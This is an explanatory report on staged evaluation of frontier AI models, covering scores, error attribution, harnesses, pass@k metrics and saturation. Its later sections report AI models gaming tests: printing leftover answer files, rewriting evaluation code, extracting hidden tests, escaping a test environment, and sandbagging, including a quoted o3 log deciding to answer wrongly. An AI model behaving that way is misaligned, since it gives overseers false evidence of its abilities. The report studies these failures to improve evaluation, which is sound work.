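# Staged evaluation of frontier AI models: accuracy, error attribution, sensitivity and uncertainty

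## Four questions that one score cannot answer

An evaluation of an AI model is a set of tasks that measures something about the model, usually how capable it is in some area. Developers evaluate their models before release, and governments test whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network. Much of this work concerns frontier models, the most capable models at the time. Most evaluations produce a single score, the percentage of tasks the model got right, which people use to rank models and track progress.

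In a staged evaluation, evaluators ask how well the model scored, then what caused its errors, then whether the result holds when the test conditions change, and finally how uncertain the result is. An invented example of two models with the same score helps show why they ask more than the first question, and it introduces the vocabulary.

Suppose a software firm wants to know whether a model can repair faulty programs. The firm writes 100 items, or individual evaluation tasks, each a small program with a single bug. Two models, A and B, attempt every item once, and each attempt is a trial. One trial per item is cheap, but language models pick their words partly at random, so the same model can pass an item in one trial and fail it in the next. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group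 of public institutes from nine countries and the European Union, recommends several trials per item, as far as the budget allows. It warns that answers vary even at the lowest randomness setting, for reasons such as the way a provider processes requests in batches.

A language model on its own only produces text. To repair a program, it needs a way to open files, run commands and read the results, which the firm has to supply. The harness is everything around the model that lets it attempt a task, including the prompt, the tools, any memory, the retries, and the limits on time or money. The firm always measures a model inside a harness, and a poorly designed harness can make a strong model look weak. Evaluators therefore put a lot of effort into elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools and settings to bring out the performance they want to measure.

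A grader then decides whether each attempt succeeded. The firm's grader is a program that runs the repaired code and compares its output with a file of correct outputs. A grader can also be a person or another AI model. Evaluators often use a model to judge essays and other open-ended answers, and the Network tells them to check the model's judgments against human ones on a representative sample.

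A and B both pass 70 items. The headline score, the single summary number that an evaluation reports, is 70% for each.

The firm could now buy the cheaper model, but someone reads the logs first. A log is the full record of an attempt, including the inputs, the model's reasoning, tool calls and outputs, and the grading. Model A's logs show that it found and fixed the bug in all 70 of its passes. In its 30 failures, it had everything it needed but misread the code and made the wrong repair. Model A therefore lacked the skill for those 30 items, at least on that attempt.

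Twenty of Model B's 30 failures come from items that need a database program that was not installed. On these items, B typed a sensible command, got an error message, tried again and ran out of attempts. The other ten failures are ordinary mistakes like A's. On 12 of its 70 passes, B found a file of correct outputs that someone had left in the working folder and wrote a program that printed the contents, instead of repairing anything. The grader compares only outputs, so it passed all 12.

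That leaves 58 real repairs, 10 real failures and 32 items on which the firm has learned little about B's skill. B's true rate on this test is 58% if it could have repaired none of the 32 and 90% if it could have repaired all of them. The headline score of 70% falls inside that range largely by chance. The firm also cannot drop the 32 items and report 58 out of 68, about 85%, because the items that need a database may be harder than the rest, and B may have used the answer file on the items where it was stuck.

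B's shortcut is a false pass, a success that does not show the ability being tested. Its missing database caused false failures, which are failures with some cause other than lack of that ability. Neither kind of error is unusual. The Network lists cases in which models search online for the answers to a benchmark (a fixed set of items that many evaluators reuse), disable checks that their work would fail, or find solution files in the test environment.

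### What each answer is for

The four questions have short names:

1. Accuracy: how well did the model score?
2. Attribution: what caused the errors?
3. Sensitivity: does the result hold when the conditions change?
4. Uncertainty: what range of values does the evidence leave open?

A question is worth asking only if its answer could change something. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AISI, summarises similar advice from France's national institute for AI evaluation. The institute recommends that evaluators with little time or money first settle what decision the work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. All four questions meet this standard, though they inform different decisions.

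The headline accuracy score is good enough for rough comparisons if the gaps are large. A buyer with ten candidate models can use it alone to drop most of them, then spend the remaining effort on the last two or three. A developer may have decided in advance to add safeguards at a certain score, and needs to know whether its model has reached it.

Error attribution is needed to decide what to repair, because an error can come from the model, the harness, the item or the grader, and each calls for a different remedy. To get better results from A, the firm needs a better model, whereas for B it needs to install one program. It should also delete the answer file before drawing any other conclusions about B. Attribution has to cover passes as well as failures, because reading only the failed attempts would miss the grader's 12 mistaken passes.

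Sensitivity matters to anyone who wants to use the result outside the exact conditions that produced it. Suppose the firm installs the database program and B's score rises from 70% to 85%. The right figure depends on whether B will have that program when the firm's staff use it. Conditions other than tools matter too. The Network asks evaluators to report how much reasoning effort they allowed the model and which company served it, because providers can run nominally the same model with materially different capabilities.

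Uncertainty affects whether to act now or gather more evidence. Passing 70 of 100 items is consistent with an underlying success rate of anywhere from about 60% to 80% on tasks of the same kind. So if a third model scored 74% on the firm's test, that would be a poor reason to switch. In the report AI 800-3, researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) fitted statistical models to the scores of 22 frontier models on three common benchmarks. In many cases, their method quantified the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do.

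The answers also affect one another. The firm could run B a thousand more times and get a very narrow range around a programming score that still includes tasks B passed by printing the answer file. This is one reason to look for causes before computing margins of error.

### Internal and external validity

Researchers have long distinguished between two kinds of validity, and an evaluation can lack either. An evaluation has internal validity when its score reflects the ability under test, and external validity when that ability carries over to real use.

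B's 70% lacks internal validity, for the reasons in the logs. A's 70% seems to have it but could still mislead the firm about how useful A would be. The test programs are small, each contains exactly one bug, and A knows that the bug is there. The firm's own software might have a million lines, and its customers might report only that "the page is slow". The Network recommends making the prompts, interaction style and task difficulty resemble actual use as far as is practical. It also counts evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, as a threat to external validity, because a model may behave differently when it notices a test than it does at work.

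The Network defines construct validity as whether an evaluation measures the concept it purports to measure, which overlaps heavily with internal validity. Writers who separate the two usually apply construct validity to the choice of tasks (is repairing small bugs a fair stand-in for "programming skill"?) and internal validity to what happened in the test itself (did the passes come from repairs?). The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, in an appendix to its safety and security chapter, requires developers to show that their model evaluations have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

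Attribution bears mostly on internal validity and sensitivity on both kinds. A precise score can lack either.

### Two other things that people call stages

The word "stage" has other uses in this field, and they are easy to confuse with the four questions.

People often speak of testing before and after a product's release. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in May 2026 CAISI, as the US government's centre for testing AI was then called, arranged with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to assess their frontier models before public release and to test further after deployment. Developers frequently give evaluators versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so that they can see what a model can do without those safeguards. All four questions come up at each of these stages in a product's life, and the answers may well differ, if only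 because the public version has its safeguards switched on.

A single task also has steps. To repair a program, a model reads the code, finds the fault, edits the file and runs the result. Some evaluators give partial credit for each step, which helps show where attempts fail. If the firm had done this, it would have seen that model B stalled on 20 items when it first called the database. This is useful evidence for attribution, but the model's steps are separate from the evaluator's own work on accuracy, attribution, sensitivity and uncertainty.

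### How official schemes divide the work

No published standard appears to set out these four questions as four stages under these names. The methods behind each question are established, and different people developed them for different purposes. A staged evaluation mainly adds a way of organizing them. Official bodies have also divided up the work of evaluation, but differently.

The most influential scheme so far is a US draft, AI 800-2, which deals with benchmarks that software can run and score automatically. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced it in January 2026. Its practices fall into three parts, in the order an evaluator would do them: defining the objectives and selecting benchmarks, implementing and running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Most of the four questions would fall under the third part, although error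 attribution also requires proper logs from the second.

The Network built its July 2026 guidance on that draft and wrote it for third-party evaluators, who are independent of the developer. Like the draft, the guidance follows sequential steps, in which evaluators define what they want to measure, choose existing evaluations that fit, design the procedure and experiment with elicitation, write the code, run it and debug it. These steps correspond closely to the first two parts of the NIST draft. The Network excludes the interpretation of results, and so most of what the third part covers.

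Even so, the guidance covers parts of the four questions. Its advice on debugging deals with shortcuts by models, evaluation awareness and errors in how models are served, along with the reporting of standard errors, which is not a debugging matter. The Network says that summary statistics such as mean accuracy are "insufficient on their own", so it wants evaluators to keep full logs of the model's work and of the judge's. It does not say in what order evaluators should work through any doubts they find in the logs. The guidance is mostly about capability tests with automatic grading. It leaves aside agentic evaluations, in which a model uses tools over many steps, and AISI reports that the members will give those particular attention next.

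A third scheme does have four stages, which are easy to confuse with the four questions, but they guide the design of a test, whereas the questions apply to a result that someone already has. NIST, in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), announced a draft in August for organisations that want to build their own assessments. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation puts an AI system through a set of "events", as in a decathlon, and collects data on the concepts it cares about. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, the organisation first sets its objectives and organises the evaluation around them, then decides what to measure, how to measure it and what the evidence means.

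NIST took comments on AI 800-2 until 31 March 2026 and on the TEVV-Athlon draft until 6 October. It seems to have finalised neither by early December. Problems at the centre behind AI 800-2 may be part of the reason. Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026), reported on 8 November that the centre had a new name, CAISSI, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. However, on 24 November NIST, in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), asked for comments on another CAISSI draft, about studies of how much AI improves people's own performance at a task. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) NIST has also outlined a possible international standard on testing and evaluating AI, but intends it as an overarching framework that does not prescribe methods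 in detail. An official rule on how to get from a score to a conclusion will probably not come soon.

The terms "verification" and "validation" are much older than AI evaluation. Engineers who simulate aircraft or reactors on computers have long practised verification, validation and uncertainty quantification. They verify that the program solves its equations correctly, validate the equations by comparing predictions with physical experiments, and estimate how far errors in the inputs and the model could shift the prediction. Attribution partly resembles verification, since both look for faults in the process that produces a result before trusting the result, and both fields are concerned with uncertainty. The resemblance weakens at validation, because an engineer can load a real beam until it bends to check the simulation, while the software firm has no such independent measurement of how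 good B is at repairing programs. Unless it puts B to work on its own code, it can only run more tests.

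## Headline performance: what the number estimates

The software firm's 70% score for model A is an estimate. What it estimates depends on the claim the firm wants to support, the exact system it tested, the wider set of tasks that its 100 items represent, and the rule for combining several trials on one item. If any of these changes, the same model can get a different score even if no one has made a mistake.

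Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, met this problem when its results on FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, did not match OpenAI's. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists some possible reasons. OpenAI might have used a stronger harness or more computing time, or it might have run an older set of 180 problems while Epoch ran a newer set of 290.

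### The claim and the harness it needs

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) advises outside evaluators to start from the claim they want to test. It distinguishes three kinds of claim and matches each to a harness.

An evaluator who makes a claim about capability under strong elicitation is claiming that a system can do a certain type of task when the setup draws out its best credible performance. Testing this requires the strongest harness that a capable user would reasonably build, with tools and a budget to match. Government tests of whether a model could help someone break into a network usually fall in this category, because a determined attacker will not settle for a bad harness. OpenAI asks evaluators to report the harness, the budget and why they think the setup is a fair proxy for the claim.

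A controlled comparison supports the claim that system A outperforms system B in a shared setup. The evaluator keeps the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and uses either one harness for every system or a small set of standard harnesses chosen beforehand.

A claim about safeguard performance describes how well the protections around a model, such as filters and monitors, hold up against a particular kind of attack. The harness used to test it should produce the strongest attack that the adversary in question could credibly mount, so a high attack success rate indicates weak safeguards. The evaluator also has to report which safeguards were on. This applies to capability claims too, because a model that refuses a task on safety grounds gets the same zero as a model that cannot do it.

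The firm's own claim doesn't fit neatly into any of these. The firm wants to know how well A will repair programs for its staff, so the best harness for its test is the one they will use, even if a more sophisticated one exists. OpenAI also sets aside claims about how a model tends to behave, rather than what it can do, because it thinks the harness's effect on such claims needs more study.

OpenAI has an interest in this advice, because it makes Codex, one of the harnesses it recommends, and a stronger harness usually gives its models better scores. But the distinction seems sound, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science draws a similar one. The Network advises evaluators to grade every model's answers in the same way, but to standardise how the models produce those answers only as far as the evaluation's purpose requires.

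### What a fixed harness hides

The Network describes elicitation as bringing out a model's abilities to the level that matters for the evaluation, which may be below the model's upper limit. For the firm, that level might be ordinary day-to-day performance. Too little elicitation leaves abilities hidden. Evaluators tune on separate items because too much tuning on the test items gives a score that will not carry over to new ones.

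A fixed harness makes models easier to compare, because if two models had the same tools, memory and number of retries, a gap in their scores more likely comes from the models. METR, an independent evaluator, estimates how long a task a model can complete, measured in human working time. According to OpenAI, METR applies the same tasks, scoring and small set of harnesses to every model in a batch. When it switched testing software, it retested models on the new software so that the switch would not look like a change in the models.

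The same harness can still suit one model much better than another. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. Its standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface (The Next Web, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*). ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% on that harness and 99.9% on one that preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long sessions. The higher score also cost less, at $19,000 rather than $26,000. OpenAI had reported a similar effect for an earlier model in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

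Both of Astra's scores are correct. The 62.7% can be compared with other models' scores on the standard harness, and the 99.9% is the better estimate of what Astra can do in these games. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the 99.9% in the same table row as 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. A footnote explains that Astra ran on OpenAI's own harness, but the table gives no harness for the Claude score, so readers cannot tell how much of the nearly 70-point gap comes from the models rather than the harnesses.

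OpenAI's scores in that announcement are also the "maximum at any effort", the best result across the settings that control how much a model reasons. This suits a claim about capability. But scores vary by chance, so the highest of five tends to be a little too high, and comparing maximums favours whichever model was tested at more settings.

Even a strong harness may not draw out a model's best performance. If the score is still rising at the largest budget an evaluator can run, OpenAI recommends reporting that score as a lower bound.

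### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

After fixing the claim and the system, the firm still has to decide which tasks the score is about. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two answers that evaluators often confuse.

Fix the system and the test conditions, and let pᵢ be the chance that a single trial on item i succeeds. If the test has n items, its benchmark accuracy is the average of these chances over exactly those items:

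B = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

Now treat the n items as a sample from a wider population of similar items, and let p(x) be the chance of success on an item x drawn at random from that population. Generalized accuracy is the expected value of that chance:

G = E[p(x)]

The two are easy to confuse because evaluators usually estimate both with the same figure, the average share of trials that succeeded. If the firm ran model A a thousand times on each of its 100 programs, it would know B almost exactly. It would still be unsure about G, because another 100 programs might have been harder. Estimates of B and G therefore need different margins of error. NIST found that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. One model is then better on the benchmark's questions, but there is no good evidence that it is better on similar ones.

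A developer who runs the same items on every new version to check that nothing has broken needs only B. The firm needs G because it is buying a model for programs it has not written yet. But despite the word "generalized", G covers only the population the items were drawn from, which here is small programs with a single bug. Even an excellent estimate of G would reveal little about A's performance on a million-line system.

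The population can also be hard to define. Evaluators often describe it by difficulty, as in "graduate-level science questions". For GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of such questions, NIST estimated how hard each question was for 22 models. These estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty the question writers had assigned. A new set of questions with the same labels could therefore be much easier or harder for a model.

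Sometimes the population is clear but the items are not a fair sample of it. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* builds a test from the 652 open problems on a website devoted to questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom chose 68 of them for their mathematical interest and difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the 68, with a budget of $300 per problem. Because Bloom did not choose the problems at random, the 3% is only an estimate of benchmark accuracy and can't be used to predict how many of the 652 the model would solve.

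### Combining several trials

Model A passed 70 of the firm's 100 items with one trial on each. It may have a 0.7 chance of fixing any program it sees, or it may always fix those 70 and never fix the other 30. The difference matters to the firm, but one trial per item is not enough to determine which is true.

With k trials on each item, evaluators commonly combine the results in one of these ways:

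- Mean accuracy is the average share of trials that succeed. It estimates the average of pᵢ.
- pass@k is the share of items on which at least one of k trials succeeds. It estimates the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ, because (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ is the chance that all k trials fail.
- pass^k is the share of items on which all k trials succeed. It estimates the average of pᵢᵏ.

The formulas assume that the trials on an item are independent, so that one attempt does not learn from another. For the two versions of model A, five trials give very different results:

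| Chance of success on each item | Mean accuracy | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 on every item | 0.7 | 0.998 | 0.168 |
| 1 on 70% of items, 0 on the rest | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The first row follows from 1 − 0.3⁵ = 0.998 and 0.7⁵ = 0.168. In the second row, extra trials change nothing because the same items pass and fail every time. Any other mix of items with a mean pass rate of 0.7 has a pass@5 between 0.7 and 0.998 and a pass^5 between 0.168 and 0.7.

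Real models fall in between, and the same mean can come from different patterns. NIST looked at two sets of questions on which a group of models averaged about 83%. One consists of word problems about simple tables, and the other asks whether arguments are logically valid. The models answered each table question more consistently across trials than each logic question, but their performance varied more from one table question to another. Repeated attempts should therefore raise pass@k more on the logic questions, and also lower pass^k more.

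OpenAI gives a cybersecurity example, SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out how software functions without seeing its source code. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 55.9% to 68.7%. If Sol had had the same 55.9% chance on every task, four independent attempts would have solved about 96% of them. Sol's much smaller gain suggests that it had little or no chance on many of the tasks.

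A smaller case shows how much the scoring rule can change a score. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro on 48 problems, each of which solved six, or 13%. Together the runs solved eight different problems, so pass@2 was 17%. They therefore had only four solved problems in common, which makes pass^2 about 8%. The runs used different harnesses, so they are not quite two trials of one system. Still, a reader who saw 8%, 13% and 17% in separate places might well think they described different models.

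pass@k is the right rule when one success is enough and someone can recognise it. An attacker can try an exploit until it works, and a mathematician can have software check each proof. It flatters a model when nobody can pick the good answer out of the five. pass^k suits work that nobody will check, such as automatic repairs that go straight to customers. The Network asks evaluators to choose a rule that reflects what they mean to measure, and to report it.

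When attempts can be repeated, OpenAI suggests also considering the expected cost of a success. If each attempt costs c dollars and succeeds with probability p, that cost is c/p. A model that succeeds 2% of the time at $50 an attempt costs $2,500 per success. That could be trivial for a well-funded group of hackers, even though a 2% score looks harmless.

Estimating pass@k for a large k is difficult with few trials. If a model solves an item once in every 20 attempts on average, five trials will all fail 77% of the time. A naive evaluator would then record the item as impossible, even though the model has a 98% chance of solving it at least once in 80 attempts. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) instead fits a flexible curve to the distribution of success rates across all items and calculates pass@k from that curve. With five trials per task, its estimates closely matched results from 80 trials.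 The estimates depend on the fitted curve, especially for rarely solved items, where the data are thinnest.

### When a benchmark saturates

A benchmark is saturated when its scores no longer help tell the strongest models apart. Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, became saturated in fourteen months. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of its 50 problems, condensing weeks of research into questions software could mark. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, and Epoch suggested AI might take decades to solve some of the problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as the Chinese technology site QbitAI reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

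By then Epoch had corrected some problems and removed others, leaving 43. Two of these are public, and the main score counts only the private ones, according to systems-analysis.ru. Each of the remaining 41 is worth about 2.4 percentage points, so 97.6% corresponds to 40 correct answers, and a better model could gain only one more.

The "saturated" claim also relied on a generous count. QbitAI explains that Epoch counted a problem as solved if any model had ever solved it, which is pass@k with the trials spread over many models and months. Astra solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved, but it did not solve every problem in its own scored run.

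Scores can bunch together well below 100%. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compiles published scores up to March 2026. The top five models on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, were within 1.3 points of each other at around 80%. The same models were 9.1 points apart on GPQA Diamond, so it still separated models that the coding test could not. It may no longer do so, since the six recent models OpenAI lists in its Astra announcement all score between 92.6% and 96.0% on it.

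Whether ARC-AGI-3 is saturated also depends on the harness. OpenAI describes it as saturated, which is fair at 99.9%, but Astra scores only 62.7% on the standard harness.

A saturated test still gives a good estimate of benchmark accuracy and can show whether a new model has got worse. But it is no longer useful for ranking the top models, and it gives only a lower bound on capability. A harder test can leave every model near zero, which makes them just as hard to rank. Astra scored only 3% on the Erdős problems, solving two of 68, but both were still open when Bloom chose the set.

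### Scores for outdated models

Sceptics often dismiss a published score because the model tested was old, or was current but had its best features turned off. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, checked how often academic papers are open to this objection. They searched a large database for papers from 2022 to early 2026, used a language model to sort 112,303 candidates, and kept the 18,574 that tested named language models on applied tasks in fields such as medicine, law and coding.

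They then placed each paper's strongest model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale and gives OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 150. The gap is the difference in score between that model and the best one publicly available when the researchers ran their tests. Across the 12,668 papers they could score, the median gap was 10.45 points. By comparison, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its later, larger Claude Opus 4.5 differ by 7.9 points. The gap was widening by about 4 points a year.

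The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could process gave the date of the tests. For the others, they assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raises the median to 14.84, and assuming a year's delay lowers it to 3.83. The median was 3.52 among the 746 papers that gave a date and had a model on the index. Researchers who record their dates may be more careful in other ways, so 3.52 is probably too low for the literature as a whole, but the headline figure of 10.45 may well be too high.

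Papers often omit the settings too. Of 524 papers on models that can reason at length before answering, only 111 reported whether the researchers had turned that feature on. Yet about half of all the abstracts (52.5%) drew conclusions about "AI" in general. So the objection is strong against the academic literature, where a reader often learns that some system failed at diagnosis or legal research without learning which system.

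This objection is weaker against any single result. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun the tests with newer models, and they warn that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". They also checked whether papers with negative conclusions had tested more outdated models than papers with positive ones, and found no sign of it.

The same lag weakens negative conclusions more than positive ones. If an old model can do a task, newer and stronger models probably can too, but its failure is weak evidence that they will fail. A narrower claim, such as "GPT-4o mini, with no tools, failed at this task in March 2025", avoids this problem. It stays true however good later models become, and a hospital that still uses GPT-4o mini needs to know it.

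## Errors that come from the test and not from the model

A score can misrepresent what a model can do even when the model is current and every setting is recorded. Model B's 70% on the software firm's test was misleading because 12 of the passes came from a leftover answer file and 20 of the failures came from a missing database program.

False passes and false failures like these can start with the model's conduct, the harness, the item or the grader. These are typical causes:

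| Source | False pass | False failure |
|---|---|---|
| Model's conduct | The model exploits a shortcut or looks up the answer | The model refuses the task or does badly on purpose |
| Harness | Leftover files or open internet access put the answer within reach | A tool is missing, instructions conflict or the time limit is too short |
| Item | The question or its answer is in the training data | The task is ambiguous or impossible |
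| Grader | The grader accepts an empty or wrong answer | The grader rejects a correct answer |

The table includes the model's conduct because a model sometimes refuses to write a program or copies one, and the evaluator then does not learn whether it could have written the program itself. The table excludes Model A's 30 failures because they were genuine mistakes, which the firm built the test to find.

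Some errors fit in two cells. B printed the answer file because the file was there and because B was disposed to use it. The firm can fix its test by deleting the file, so it can attribute the error to the harness. B's developer should worry more about B's behavior, since B may look for similar shortcuts in real use.

### Passes that do not show the ability

Reward hacking means getting credit through a shortcut in the task, the grader or the harness, without doing the work the evaluator wants to measure. It can have a large effect on METR's estimate of a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model has an even chance of completing. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was at first about 13 hours. According to OpenAI, human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from reward hacking, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours without them. METR (2026) calculated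 in January that horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023, so the correction equals nearly five months of progress at that rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the usual check for such errors. Staff run each task six times and flag suspicious runs by hand, by keyword search and with language models. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide on any changes to the scores.

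The shortcuts can be elaborate. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions on one task to learn about the hidden tests. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects similar cases from published reports and hundreds of logs. Some agents rewrote the evaluation code so that it always reported success. On SWE-bench, some agents read the software project's later history, which contained the fix.

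Contamination means that the items, their answers or close variants were in the model's training data, or that the model could find them during the test. Kirgis and colleagues describe web-browsing agents that were given factual questions to research. Some of them came across the benchmark's dataset on a public website, remarked in their reasoning that they had found "a benchmark for testing AI systems", and copied the answers. Evaluators can guard against memorised answers with private or newly written items. They can also cut off the internet to prevent searching, but even that may not be enough. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that a model under test had left its test environment to look for the answers.

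Some people argue that evaluators should not disqualify such passes, because an unexpected solution still works and finding it took some capability. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a benchmark exists to predict how a model will do elsewhere, so it matters whether the model would still succeed after a small change in the setup. This seems right for the software firm, because its customers will not supply an answer file with each bug. It is less convincing for a test of hacking skill, where getting at hidden files is part of the skill being tested.

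Whether a result is a clever solution or a false pass depends on the claim being tested, so evaluators should state in the instructions which strategies are allowed. METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task disallows. It believes the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

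### Failures that do not show a lack of ability

A refusal is an attempt in which the model declines the task, usually on safety grounds. Kirgis and colleagues recount that researchers at the UK's AISI found refusals had made them underestimate models on a cybersecurity test. Sometimes a model ended the attempt abruptly, and sometimes it stopped engaging with the task, which is easier to mistake for inability.

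Sandbagging is when a model does badly on purpose because a good result would conflict with one of its objectives. In tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, OpenAI's o3 sometimes underperformed on science questions to stay deployed. In one log, it predicted a penalty for doing too well at physics and concluded that "we should intentionally answer incorrectly".

Apollo later gave GPT-5.5 a reason to sandbag by letting it know that high scores might lead its developers to block its release or make it unlearn knowledge. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 still scored 100% on two of the tests and 99.6% on a third. This is good evidence that the model did not sandbag on those tests, but weaker evidence about other situations, because in 52% of the samples the model's reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected its alignment was being tested.

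Some failures come from faults in the harness. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit research lab, raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing missing software packages. In another evaluation, the benchmark's instructions were to abstain when unsure, but the harness's instructions were to return as much as possible. Kirgis and colleagues report that in many evaluations, tool errors account for more than half of all failed tasks. Some of these errors can be the model's fault, since typing a wrong command also counts as a tool error.

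A harness can suit a model badly even when no single part of it is faulty, as with Astra on ARC-AGI-3. Another example comes from CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, published by the benchmark's Princeton team in December 2025, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the team's standard harness and 78% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness for programming. The older Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points higher with the standard harness, so switching every model to Claude Code would not have fixed the problem.

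### Broken items and faulty graders

A broken item is one that a capable model can fail because the task is ambiguous, impossible or inconsistent with its answer key. The benchmark τ-Bench Airline has many. Its agent plays an airline customer service worker who talks to a simulated customer, looks things up in a database and must follow a written policy. Kirgis and colleagues checked its 50 tasks and found errors in 25. In nine tasks the answer key contradicted the policy, so an agent that followed the policy would fail. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

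Across 13 agents, the average pass^5 (success in all five trials) was 20.8% on the full set and 40.0% on the 25 sound tasks. The average on the other 25 must therefore have been under 2%, as we would expect if those tasks were nearly impossible to pass reliably.

A grading fault is a wrong verdict on an answer. Citing METR, Kirgis and colleagues report that a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks used in METR's time horizon estimates, understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%. They also report that strict grading on CORE-Bench understated Opus 4.5's performance by 17%.

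The original account of the CORE-Bench case differs slightly. The 17 is the difference in percentage points between 78% and 95%, so the corrected score is more than a fifth higher than the raw one. It is unclear whether the 16% for Sonnet 4.5 is also a difference in points. Strict grading was only part of the problem on CORE-Bench. The team had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a margin calculated from the three results. When the results were identical, the margin was zero, and the grader rejected correct answers over tiny rounding differences. Other tasks had more than one valid interpretation, but the grader accepted only one. The team checked the model's answers by hand and accepted them on eight tasks. They deleted a ninth task because the paper's code needed a dataset from a web address that no longer worked.

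Nobody noticed most of these errors while agents were weak. When the team built the benchmark, the best agent scored around 20%, so it failed about 36 of the 45 tasks. The nine faulty tasks could explain at most a quarter of those failures. Opus 4.5 with Claude Code failed only ten tasks, and two after the corrections. As models improve, the share of their failures that come from the test tends to rise, so it makes sense to check the last unsolved tasks by hand before calling them hard.

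Graders can also be too generous. The team mentions that τ-Bench once counted empty responses as successes. Kirgis and colleagues cite a METR study in which project maintainers would have rejected nearly half of the SWE-bench solutions that passed the automatic tests, often over code quality or readability. Those are false passes if the claim is that the model can write code a project would accept, but not if the claim is only that it can make the tests pass.

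Errors can also arise after grading. METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve that relates the length of a task to the chance of success. It made a mistake in applying regularisation, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. METR (2026) reports that fixing the mistake, with no change to the trials or verdicts, lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones.

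### How often the software is at fault

No one seems to have counted how many published scores are wrong for reasons like these. The nearest evidence comes from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), who studied 57 evaluation harnesses in *Towards Evaluation Engineering*. They use "harness" more broadly than this report does, to include the software that loads the questions and computes the scores. They collected 19,638 bug reports, feature requests and questions that users had posted on the harnesses' public pages, and used a language model to sort the 16,560 relevant ones by root cause.

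Missing features were the largest category, at 24.3% of reports, followed by poor documentation at 20.3% and missing input and output checks at 17.2%. Code that ran but computed a wrong result accounted for 8.3%, or nearly 1,400 reports. Such errors were the largest group among reports about the scoring stage, at 25.9%.

These are shares of complaints, and they probably understate the problem of wrong scores, because users notice and report a crash, while a score of 61% that should have been 68% looks normal. The categories are also rough. Two of the researchers labelled a sample separately and chose the same root cause only 78% of the time. But the study shows that scoring code has enough known errors that an evaluator shouldn't trust it just because it runs. Only five of the 57 programs can alert a user when a score drops between runs.

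### Correcting the score

When evaluators find a false result, they can count it as a failure, drop it or rerun the trial without the fault. This choice can affect the score more than the model's real performance does.

Suppose a model attempts one item six times. It passes honestly twice, passes by a shortcut three times, and fails once.

| Treatment of the three shortcut passes | Score on the item |
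|---|---|
| Leave them as passes | 5 of 6, or 83% |
| Drop them | 2 of 3, or 67% |
| Count them as failures | 2 of 6, or 33% |
| Remove the shortcut and rerun them | Between 2 and 5 of 6 |

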